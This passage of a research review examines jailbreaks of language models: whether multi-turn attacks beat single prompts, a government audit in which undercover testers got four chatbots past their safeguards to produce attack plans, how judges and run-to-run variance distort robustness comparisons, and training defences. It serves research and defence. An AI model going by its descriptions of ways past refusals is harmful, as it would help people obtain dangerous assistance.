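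Commitment is the most relevant technique here because it adds a turn. It raised compliance by 36 points, compared with an average of about 12 for the other six. But its control was the direct request alone, so the two versions differed in more than commitment. The earlier exchange also gave the model an example of itself answering a similar question, which is a many-shot prompt with one example. It may also have made the conversation look more like ordinary chemistry teaching. A control with a first exchange on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

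Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their best guess is that pretraining text contains many people who keep commitments and defer to experts, and that human feedback then rewards agreeable answers. This explanation attributes the problem to what the model learned in both stages and doesn't depend on their order.

They also infer that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because reasoning models were still susceptible. The evidence for this is weak. Their earlier study found a rise of about 40 points in GPT-4o mini, but it used a different, easier request, and neither study tested the same model with and without reasoning. The models' reasoning did sometimes identify an attempt at flattery, so it may give some protection.

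### How much do the turns add?

Published comparisons often show much higher attack success rates over several turns than in one. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and to feedback from the model's earlier answers.

Extra attempts could explain much of the difference. If a single attempt succeeds 35% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 88% of the time, slightly more than the 86% from five turns. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others, so five tries at the same request would probably succeed less than 88% of the time. Still, a fair comparison has to give the single-turn attacker five tries as well.

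*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or just a larger search budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It asks researchers to report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation starts afresh between trials, and whether success means one harmful answer or a completed harmful task, which can be much harder to achieve.

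*MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations of two to six turns with automatically generated single prompts for the same harmful aims. Jailbreaks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose. But the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so they had apparently already worked on at least one model. This may have given them an advantage over the new single-turn prompts.

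*M2S* (2025) gives the best reason to doubt that the turns themselves matter. It combined each multi-turn jailbreak conversation into one prompt and found that these single prompts often worked as well as the originals or better. They keep the content but have no gradual build-up and no earlier answers for the model to be consistent with, so how a request is framed and divided may matter more than the back-and-forth. However, the combined prompts have an unusual format, which could itself make the model vulnerable if safety data doesn't cover it.

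A large average gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks can also come mostly from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that make payments and counted unauthorized transfers. Across six categories of attack, the rate was about 14 times as high with several turns as with one. Nearly all of the difference came from one technique based on forged receipts, which succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn trials. In the other five categories combined, the rate roughly doubled, from 9 successes in 34,453 trials to 18 in 32,730. At a separate level of the test, about half of the multi-turn outcomes occurred on the first turn, so later turns could not have contributed to them.

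These agents' task differs from answering harmful questions, and *APort Vault* warns against generalising from it. Even so, in studies of harmful questions too, a single ratio for "multi-turn attacks" may describe one attack that happens to need two steps.

### Safety data made of conversations

If the problem is missing data, adding conversations to the safety data should reduce it. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. Two safety methods that train on single turns gave 3-billion-parameter models safety scores of 73.2 and 73.5 on single-turn tests, but 26.9 and 23.8 on multi-turn tests. The paper's proposed method, which trains on conversations, improved both multi-turn and single-turn safety.

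The kind of conversation used in training matters too. *X-Teaming* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 14,000 conversations from a new safety dataset, XGuard-Train, and compared it with a model trained on an older multi-turn dataset, SafeMTData. The average success rate of two multi-turn attacks was 20.8% with XGuard-Train and 29.0% with SafeMTData. On harmful single-turn prompts from the WildGuard test, the rates were 23.7% and 27.3%, against 25.8% for a baseline model. SafeMTData may have slightly weakened single-turn safety, but the 1.5-point difference from the baseline is too small to rely on. The team that built XGuard-Train also chose the attacks, which may favour its dataset.

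A preference dataset can cover conversations without any change to the DPO loss. *MUSE* (2025) replaces the single request in each pair with the conversation so far, so an example has the form

(c, y, y_safe),

where c is the history up to and including the latest request, y is the unsafe answer and y_safe is a safer rewrite by the model itself. Some examples come from the turn where an attack succeeded. Others come from earlier turns at which the conversation had become risky. An automated search explores how each conversation might continue, and a turn counts as risky if

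Q/N > τ,

where Q is the total risk score of the continuations tried from that turn, N is the number of tries and τ is a threshold. Training on these earlier turns might teach a model to change course before it reaches the harmful request, which data about final answers alone wouldn't do.

Such training can also make a model suspicious of any long conversation, or teach it to recognise only the attacks it has seen. *ShallowDefend* tests for both problems. The training data combines five families of multi-turn attack with harmless conversations that receive helpful answers, and every competing method trains on the same data. The tests use harmful requests from another source, three multi-turn benchmarks not used in training, and two tests of over-refusal. Success on unseen attacks would be much better evidence that training on conversations fills the gap than success on the training attacks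 alone.

*TRACE*, by contrast, trains only on single requests with preferred and rejected answers, but it changes the training objective and tests on multi-turn attacks. A large gain would mean that a better objective can reduce the multi-turn weakness using existing single-turn data, so a shortage of training conversations isn't the only cause.

### The GAO's covert tests

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office released *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, an audit of four widely used chatbots. That spring, undercover investigators had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violent attacks. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving explosives and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid.

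Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with what the audit calls common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, the investigators judged the information feasible, though *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions misplaced roads in one plan. GAO notes that none of the information was new and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it in hours instead of weeks or months.

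*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the full audit, gives the most relevant details on multi-turn prompting. The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers, and these worked. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy.

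By that count, more than 99% of the responses were acceptable, yet the investigators still obtained a plan they considered usable. The acceptable answers may have added up to a harmful whole, or the three bad answers may have contained most of the important information. A test that grades answers one at a time would detect only the second problem.

The audit provides little evidence about why the safeguards failed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform only once and didn't disclose which platform produced which result, so there is no success rate to compare with a single-turn baseline. Improvised follow-ups also gave the investigators extra attempts. The tests covered whole products, whose filters and account checks can fail separately from the model's training.

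The companies' replies don't settle the question either. Google said that the tests used earlier models. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings but didn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. In that case, the model would be failing to recognize a false context, which can happen in a single turn or over many.

### Do these prompts exploit the training order?

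Good evidence supports the modest claim that multi-turn prompts exploit gaps in what safety data covers. Models with single-turn safety training did much worse in conversations, and late training on conversations helped. The claim about training order is stronger because it requires that the same data in a different order would have left the model less vulnerable to these prompts in particular.

None of the mechanisms above requires a particular order of training stages, and neither do the two failure modes of Wei and colleagues. A model could learn all of these habits from one mixed dataset. Late training on conversations works, which also counts against the idea that safety data has to come early to help.

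Order could still matter indirectly. If a developer trains a model on safety conversations and then on a large set of ordinary helpful ones, the second set could erode what the model learned from the first, as in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where placing web text after safety text removed the safety text's protection. The multi-turn weakness would then depend on order, but the remedy might be to put safety data last or mix it in rather than move it to the beginning.

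A fairly small experiment could test this with one instruction-tuned checkpoint and two datasets, one of safety conversations and one of ordinary conversations. Some copies of the checkpoint would train on the safety data first, some on the safety data last, and some on a mixture of the two datasets. All copies would see the same examples for the same number of steps, and each order would be repeated with several random seeds. Researchers would then attack every copy with the same harmful aims, the same number of attempts and the same judge, once in a single turn and once over several.

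The quantity of interest is not the multi-turn success rate itself, since a change of order might strengthen or weaken refusal across the board. It is the change in the gap,

Δ = (M_first − S_first) − (M_last − S_last),

where M and S are the multi-turn and single-turn success rates, and the subscripts give the position of the safety data. With invented numbers, suppose the rates are 50% and 10% when safety comes first and 44% and 4% when it comes last. Order has improved refusal, but the gap is 40 points both times and Δ is zero. If the multi-turn rate with safety last were 20% instead, the gap would shrink to 16 points and Δ would be 24. That would be evidence that order affects multi-turn prompts specifically.

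The design needs two more controls. Replacing the safety conversations with an equal amount of single-turn safety data would measure the effect of coverage, which could then be compared with the effect of order. Combining each test conversation into a single prompt, as *M2S* does, would show whether any effect depends on splitting the content across turns or only on the content itself.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Lu and colleagues tested only plain requests, and the reflections that Minder and colleagues placed early or late were comments on documents, not safety conversations. A university group could afford to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset the size of the XGuard-Train subset, even with several seeds for each order. Moving the conversations into pretraining would cost far more, but a clear result from fine-tuning would help show whether it is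 worth trying.

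## Comparing jailbreak robustness between pipelines

An experiment on training order compares the attack success rates of two pipelines to judge which is more robust. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such rates to survival rates in a medical trial. Each rate estimates an underlying probability. Comparing them makes sense only if the two probabilities mean the same thing and the test measures both accurately.

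Comparisons often violate the first condition by using different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model, one with an 89% success rate from 392 attempts per request and the other with 31% from a single attempt. These figures don't show which attack is better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on one model, which turned one attack's lead of 32 percentage points into a deficit of 50. A fair comparison of two pipelines therefore needs the same number and arrangement of attempts on both.

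### What the prompt sets measure

The choice of prompts can also make a comparison misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study. Models in that study had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. On a set like this, a pipeline can have a lower attack success rate because its model refuses questions it should answer.

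Five public datasets appear repeatedly in research on refusal. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a shared set of harmful requests and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) addressed the problem that earlier judges counted many useless answers as successful attacks.

| Prompt set | Requests | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with supporting context | Comparing attacks and defences |
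| StrongREJECT | Forbidden requests, with a scoring method | Measuring how useful a harmful answer is |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests in 44 categories | Finding which subjects a model fails to refuse |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Testing whether a model can tell them apart |
| OR-Bench | Mostly harmless or borderline requests that look harmful | Measuring over-refusal |

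*aiXamine* (2025) quotes a typical over-refusal question, how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A high compliance rate is good on such questions and bad on the harmful ones, so averaging the rate over all five sets would be meaningless.

Plain requests and jailbreaks also need separate scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties. Suppose pipeline A fails on 2% of plain requests and 20% of the same requests under attack, while pipeline B fails on 12% and 25%. A is safer in both conditions, but the attack raises its failure rate by 18 points and B's by 13. Reporting only the increase would make B look better, even though A is the better choice for most purposes.

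### Refusal detectors and harm classifiers

A refusal detector records whether the model declined a request. The simplest version, which Lu and colleagues used, looks for common refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A harm classifier records whether the answer gives harmful help. The two can disagree, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal, or contain a refusal phrase and still give harmful help.

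| Answer to a harmful request | Success by phrase matching? | Success by an accurate harm classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines with a common phrase | No | No |
| Declines in unusual words | Yes | No |
| Translates the request instead of answering it | Yes | No |
| Apologises, then gives harmful help | No | Yes |
| Gives harmful help straight away | Yes | Yes |

StrongREJECT's scoring method combines both questions. Its score is

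z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A vague answer with s = 2 and c = 3 scores 0.375. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so they would count this answer as a failed attack even though the model didn't refuse.

Researchers tested eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests per model for each attack. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, phrase matching counted 144 successes out of 150, while a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4. The two judges may not have scored the same candidate answers, which could account for part of this gap. But when the researchers read one model's 50 final answers, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

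Harm judges can also disagree with each other. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, a trained harm classifier labeled none of 150 cases as successful, while the StrongREJECT-style judge labeled 56 as successful. For the translation attack, the classifier labeled far more cases as successful than that judge did, so neither is consistently stricter.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that the people agreed with, and recall is the share of truly harmful answers the judge caught. The last column, calculated from these two figures, shows the attack success rate each judge would report.

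| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a stronger model would probably do better. Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. This improves the HarmBench classifier's figure, lowering it from 53% to 44%, but makes the Qwen figures less accurate because their main error is missed harm. Correcting for both false positives and missed harm requires dividing by recall as well.

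An error that affects both pipelines equally may do little damage to a comparison. Unequal errors are worse. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. They give an example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, the measured rate is 46%. With 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, it is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

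Training can change how a model declines, which can make a judge's accuracy differ between pipelines. *INSEP* (2026) compared phrase matching with a model judge on 500 harmful prompts for each of two defences. The two methods agreed on 88% of answers under the first defence and 65% under the second. The second defence often made the model give a polite non-answer without a refusal phrase. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the HarmBench judge matched human labels 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in another.

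Jailbreaks make answers even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges did only slightly better than chance on answers to several common attacks. This result probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The paper also points out that repeated attempts make a false success more likely with any judge that sometimes flags safe answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, an attack that collects 50 safe answers per request has about a 39% chance of a false success.

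*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that evaluators which split the judgement into parts matched human labels better than those that give a single verdict, even with the same underlying model. Human labels are also imperfect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators disagreed on about 11% of XSTest answers, mostly ones that gave partial help.

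### A second pretraining run

Even a perfect judge scores only one of the models that a pipeline could have produced. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such models differ. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with 1 billion parameters. It includes three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, which are pretraining datasets with different sources and filtering. The runs for each recipe differ in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

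Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same SFT and DPO, with Tülu 3's safety data in the SFT stage. They ran this training twice from each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The WildGuard classifier labelled refusals, and a model's failure rate on each prompt was the share of its answers that weren't refusals.

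They then correlated these failure rates between every pair of models. Twenty answers give a noisy estimate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To remove this effect they used

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ ρ_b),

where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's failure rates are across two halves of its own answers. The table also shows how often a prompt that breaks one model at least 90% of the time does the same to the other, and how often the best of 91 attack templates is the same for both.

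| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompt carries over (%) | Same best template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 | 67 |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9 | 27 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 | |

Repeating pretraining on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested one recipe at 150 million and 300 million parameters, where the gap between shared and separate runs was slightly larger than at 1 billion.

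The effect doesn't seem to come from the seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed. Models from the original and the two repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the correlation for models from separate runs than for models that share a run. Processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences seem to be enough to make two runs diverge.

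The ranking of attacks can also change between pretraining runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from another run on the same data. Failure rates on 50 random prompts were enough to identify a model's pretraining run from the 75 candidates 98% of the time.

In 21 of the 25 recipes, separate runs agreed almost perfectly on how strongly each prompt registered as harmful in the model's activations. In one recipe, Chang and colleagues also edited a model so that a single value per prompt, measured just before the answer, matched another run's. The edit moved the correlation about halfway to the level of models that share a run. The runs may therefore differ mainly in how they turn recognition of harm into refusal, which is the step that Cao and colleagues found that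 benign fine-tuning disrupts.

The results above concern which prompts break a model. The data recipe matters more for how often a model breaks, explaining 49% of the variance in the average failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. But the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with a different refusal detector, the recipe explained 23% and the pretraining run 49%. Ranking two recipes using one model of each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

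The absolute failure rates are less reliable. The average was 52.8% according to the WildGuard classifier, but 27.8% after correction against human labels, because WildGuard missed many refusals. Human labels on four of the models still showed a higher correlation within a run than between runs, so WildGuard's errors didn't produce that result.

For small models, the study by Chang and colleagues gives the best available estimate of how far apart two pipelines can score by chance. However, it did not vary the order of training stages, and its training stopped before RL. Nobody has shown that models with many billions of parameters vary as much between runs.

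### A difference of five points

Suppose pipeline A fails on 20 of 200 prompts and pipeline B on 30, for attack success rates of 10% and 15%. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

0.05 ± 1.96 · √(0.10 · 0.90/200 + 0.15 · 0.85/200) = 0.05 ± 0.065,

or from −1.5 to 11.5 points. The data are compatible with no difference at all.

This calculation wastes some information, because both pipelines answered the same prompts and a difficult prompt tends to be difficult for both. If b prompts break only A and c prompts break only B, the standard error of the difference is

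√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

Suppose 15 prompts break both pipelines, 5 break only A and 15 break only B. The interval then runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points and excludes zero. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper gives only the two percentages, so researchers should publish the result for each prompt.

The narrower interval still describes only these two models. It shows how much the difference might change with other prompts, but a claim about pipelines also has to allow for other runs. In Chang and colleagues' models, the average failure rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. With one model per pipeline, the variance from this source is

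2 · (2.7² + 2.1²) = 23.4 squared points.

Adding it to the variance from the matched prompts widens the interval to between −5.4 and 15.4 points. That may be too wide for this example, because Chang and colleagues measured the variation at failure rates near 53%, and rates of 10% or 15% leave less room for variation. If the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the interval runs from −2.6 to 12.6 points, which still includes zero.

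Adding prompts would barely narrow the margin of error. Under the larger estimate of variation between runs, increasing the number of prompts from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the margin from ±10.4 to ±9.6 points, while testing four models per pipeline, each with its own pretraining run, would reduce it to ±6.4. Even with unlimited prompts, a researcher would need about eight runs of each pipeline for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

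Detecting large effects takes far fewer runs. Maini and colleagues got a drop of nearly 24 points by adding safety data to pretraining, which is about five times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. The comparison is rough because their models and tests differed from those used to estimate that standard deviation.

Researchers who change only the later stages need far fewer pretraining runs if they start both pipelines from the same base model. The variation between pretraining runs then largely cancels out, so about three base models would be enough to detect a 5-point difference under the same assumptions. One base model is not enough, because the effect of order might depend on the model. For example, Lu and colleagues found a 15-point effect of order using a single pretraining run, and another run might have given a larger or smaller effect.

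### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks prepared without studying the model. An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

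More recent tests of prompt injection found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. These results concern hidden instructions, so the gap for jailbreaks may be different.

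Fixed tests can also favour one pipeline by accident. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Models from the same pretraining run failed almost as often, but models from a different run on the same data failed about 7% less often in relative terms. If a researcher tests pipelines A and B on jailbreaks collected by attacking A, B has a small advantage just because it produced a different model.

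An adaptive test avoids this by attacking each model separately, as Sam and colleagues did with adversarial suffixes. But it can miss differences between pipelines when the attack budget is large. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. If both pipelines eventually fail on 95% of requests, the final rates don't show whether one took more work to break. Reporting the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would be more informative, since an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts is easier to notice and block.

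The attack effort also has to be equal across pipelines. An automated search should get the same budget and number of repeats on each one. Human testers shouldn't know which pipeline they are attacking, since they may try harder against the one they expect to fail.

Neither kind of test replaces the other. A fixed set of prompts is practical to run on every checkpoint, and other researchers can reproduce the results. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists tests on existing datasets, attacks by human testers and automated attacks as separate kinds of evidence, and recommends regular reassessment as new jailbreaks appear.

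### A minimum design for testing order

A convincing claim that one training order gives more robust models than another needs at least the following:

1. Both pipelines train on the same examples, the same number of times and with the same amount of computation, so that only the order differs.
2. Each order has several independent runs. If only the later stages change, both orders start from the same set of base models. If pretraining changes, each order needs its own pretraining runs.
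3. Researchers test every model after each stage and again after benign fine-tuning, because pipelines with equal refusal rates after SFT can differ in refusal erosion later.
4. The tests include plain requests, fixed jailbreaks and adaptive attacks, with equal budgets for both orders.
5. A refusal detector and a harm classifier score the same saved answers, and people check a sample from each pipeline.
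6. Over-refusal and general ability appear next to the attack success rates.

Researchers should also choose the main comparison before they see the results. Six tests at four checkpoints make 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance even if the pipelines were equally robust. The confidence interval for the main comparison should account for variation between runs as well as between prompts.

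No published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions, but a small-scale version would be affordable if it changed only the later stages. Chang and colleagues needed about 32 processor-hours to post-train and test one model with 1 billion parameters. Testing two orders on five of DataDecide's public base models, with two post-training seeds each, would therefore take about 640 processor-hours and cost roughly $1,300 at $2 per hour. Benign fine-tuning, adaptive attacks and human labels would cost extra. Pretraining is more expensive. Chang and colleagues used about 745 processor-hours for a single pretraining run, so eight runs for each of two orders would cost about $24,000 before any post-training.

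## Remedies at each stage of training

No experiment has yet settled how much training order matters, but developers can already defend against jailbreaks at several points. Filtering pretraining data or adding safety reflections to it requires a new pretraining run. Most of the other remedies start from an existing model and cost far less. Some change how the model learns to refuse, others protect its refusals from later tuning or repair them afterward, and classifiers outside the model leave it unchanged.

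### Refusing at any point in an answer

Safety data nearly always puts the refusal at the start of the answer, and models seem to learn the position along with the refusal. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that 478 of Llama 3 8B Instruct's 480 refusals under six kinds of attack began within the first five tokens.

Their method, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. The first is close to the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. Each of those has only one switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, so the second part adds one at every token. For a harmful request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the loss is

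L = −log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎) − Σₜ log π(sorry | x, h₍<t₎),

where k is a random length, "sorry" is a token that begins a refusal, and the sum runs over every position in h. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to produce them.

The gradient given earlier suggests why the sum helps. A model gives "sorry" almost no probability in the middle of a harmful answer, so every position there, as well as the opening, produces a large update.

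Yuan and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on 60,000 general examples and 3,000 harmful requests, and judged the answers by hand. These are the attack success rates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Safety training | Request disguised as a coding task (%) | Request presented as text to continue (%) | Average of six attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
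| With recovery examples | 88.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| With both | 21.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Recovery examples alone didn't help against the coding disguise, where the harmful request appears only partway through the answer. DPO on the same safe and harmful answers left the average at about 61%, so having harmful answers in the data doesn't alone explain the benefit.

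The method also increased over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 18.0% probably understates over-refusal, because the test used the remaining XSTest questions, which resemble the added ones. On the finished Llama 3 70B Instruct, the method cut attack success from 34.9% to 2.2%, while the average score on three ability tests fell from 89.3 to 87.0.

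Training pushes every position towards the same token, which may also create a weakness that nobody seems to have tested. Labunets' work on varied refusal openings suggests that this would concentrate refusal in few directions, and an attacker with the weights might then find refusal easier to remove. The main experiments don't cover further fine-tuning, and the training data has no multi-turn conversations. Yuan and colleagues tested prefilling with one opening that starts like a refusal and then changes course. The model stayed safe on every request, but they give no rate for an ordinary model.

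### Checking an answer before giving it

A disguised request can be hard to recognise as harmful, but a harmful answer is usually easy to recognise. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, therefore train a model to first write a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give. The model then analyses whether the summary breaks a written safety policy, and answers or declines. A provider can hide the summary and analysis from the user.

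Cao, Xu and colleagues used their dataset, ReSA, to fine-tune two finished assistants. ReSA has 80,426 examples, of which about 35,000 are harmful requests and 45,000 are harmless, including 29,000 written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers also trained versions with GRPO, rewarding safe summaries, safe final answers, and helpful answers to harmless requests.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success is the average over plain requests and seven sets of jailbreaks, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Ability is the average score on tests in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

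| Defence | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.7 | 6.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard, a separate filter | 12.9 | 6.4 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary SFT on WildJailbreak | 15.1 | 5.2 | 54.5 |
| STAIR, another safety-reasoning method | 5.4 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| ReSA, SFT | 4.2 | 2.8 | 59.8 |
| ReSA, RL | 0.4 | 0.8 | 57.6 |

The SFT version is weaker against attacks that adapt to it. PAIR, an attack that automatically rewrites each request, succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model, 30.4% after SFT and 3.2% after RL. These figures come from Llama Guard, which also supplied the safety reward for RL, so the 3.2% may be too low. However, the HarmBench classifier gives a similarly low rate for the RL version, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned to score well on Llama Guard.

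The answer format itself seems to help. A model trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak requests answered in this format resisted several attacks better than one trained on 262,000 ordinary WildJailbreak examples. In a test of Qwen2.5 7B on a smaller set of attacks, 500 ReSA examples gave about the same protection as the full dataset. Both results add to the evidence that the kind of safety example matters more than the number.

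The check raised the Qwen model's running time on a set of mathematics problems from 58 to 77 seconds. A version trained to skip the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds. On harmful requests, both versions were faster than the original model, because a refusal is shorter than a harmful answer.

ReSA also improved resistance to prefilling, but the main experiments don't test what happens after further fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can read the hidden summary, which may contain harmful information. RL reduced this problem by making the summaries safer.

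### Written safety reasoning

ReSA is one of several methods that train a model to reason about safety in writing before it answers. Another, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason over a written policy without drafting an answer first. Cao, Xu and colleagues tested their own version of deliberative alignment on two sets of jailbreaks. Its attack success rate was 10.0%, compared with 6.7% for ReSA after SFT and 50.0% for the original Llama model. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning about the policy, and less of it from drafting the answer.

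Small datasets can have large effects here too. Latif and colleagues cite STAR-1, a dataset whose 1,000 examples raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average safety rate from 45.4% to 93.3%. Another dataset they cite cut a similar model's average attack success rate from 63.3% to 6.7%. Both models started with weak refusals, which left a lot of room for improvement. Yong and Bach's remedy for self-jailbreaking needed only 50 examples.

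Over-refusal varies widely between these methods. On XSTest, the rate was 36% for STAIR and 48% for Realsafe-r1, which trains on safety reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. It was only 2.8% for both ReSA and the version of deliberative alignment, so safety reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate. The large share of harmless requests in ReSA's training data may explain its low rate, but the comparison doesn't isolate that factor.

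### Adversarial training on activations

A jailbreak prompt changes a model's activations so that it complies. Developers can train against such changes without finding the prompts that cause them. At each training step, a search looks for the small shift δ in the activations a that makes the refusal r least likely. The update then trains the model to refuse anyway:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log π_θ(r | x, a + δ).

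The limit ε sets how large a shift the model has to withstand. A jailbreak that moves the activations further, or in a way the search misses, can still succeed.

A variant called refusal-feature adversarial training removes the refusal direction instead of running a general search, and trains the model to refuse without it. If this works, refusal should come to depend on more than one direction, which is also the aim of varied refusal openings.

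Yuan and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison, noting that some defences multiply the computation needed to train or run a model by anywhere from several times to thousands of times. Their results therefore don't show whether adversarial training would have beaten decoupled refusal training.

### Preparing a model for later tuning

A developer can also try to make refusals harder for others to remove. Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning on harmful examples during safety training and looks for weights from which it achieves less. One method of this kind, Booster, minimises

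L_safe(θ) + λ · [ L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − α · g/‖g‖) ],

where L_safe is the ordinary loss on safety data, L_harm is the loss on harmful answers and g is the gradient of L_harm. The bracket measures how much one simulated step of harmful training would lower L_harm. A small value means that an attacker's first step gains little. The penalty looks only one step ahead, however, and an attacker can take thousands.

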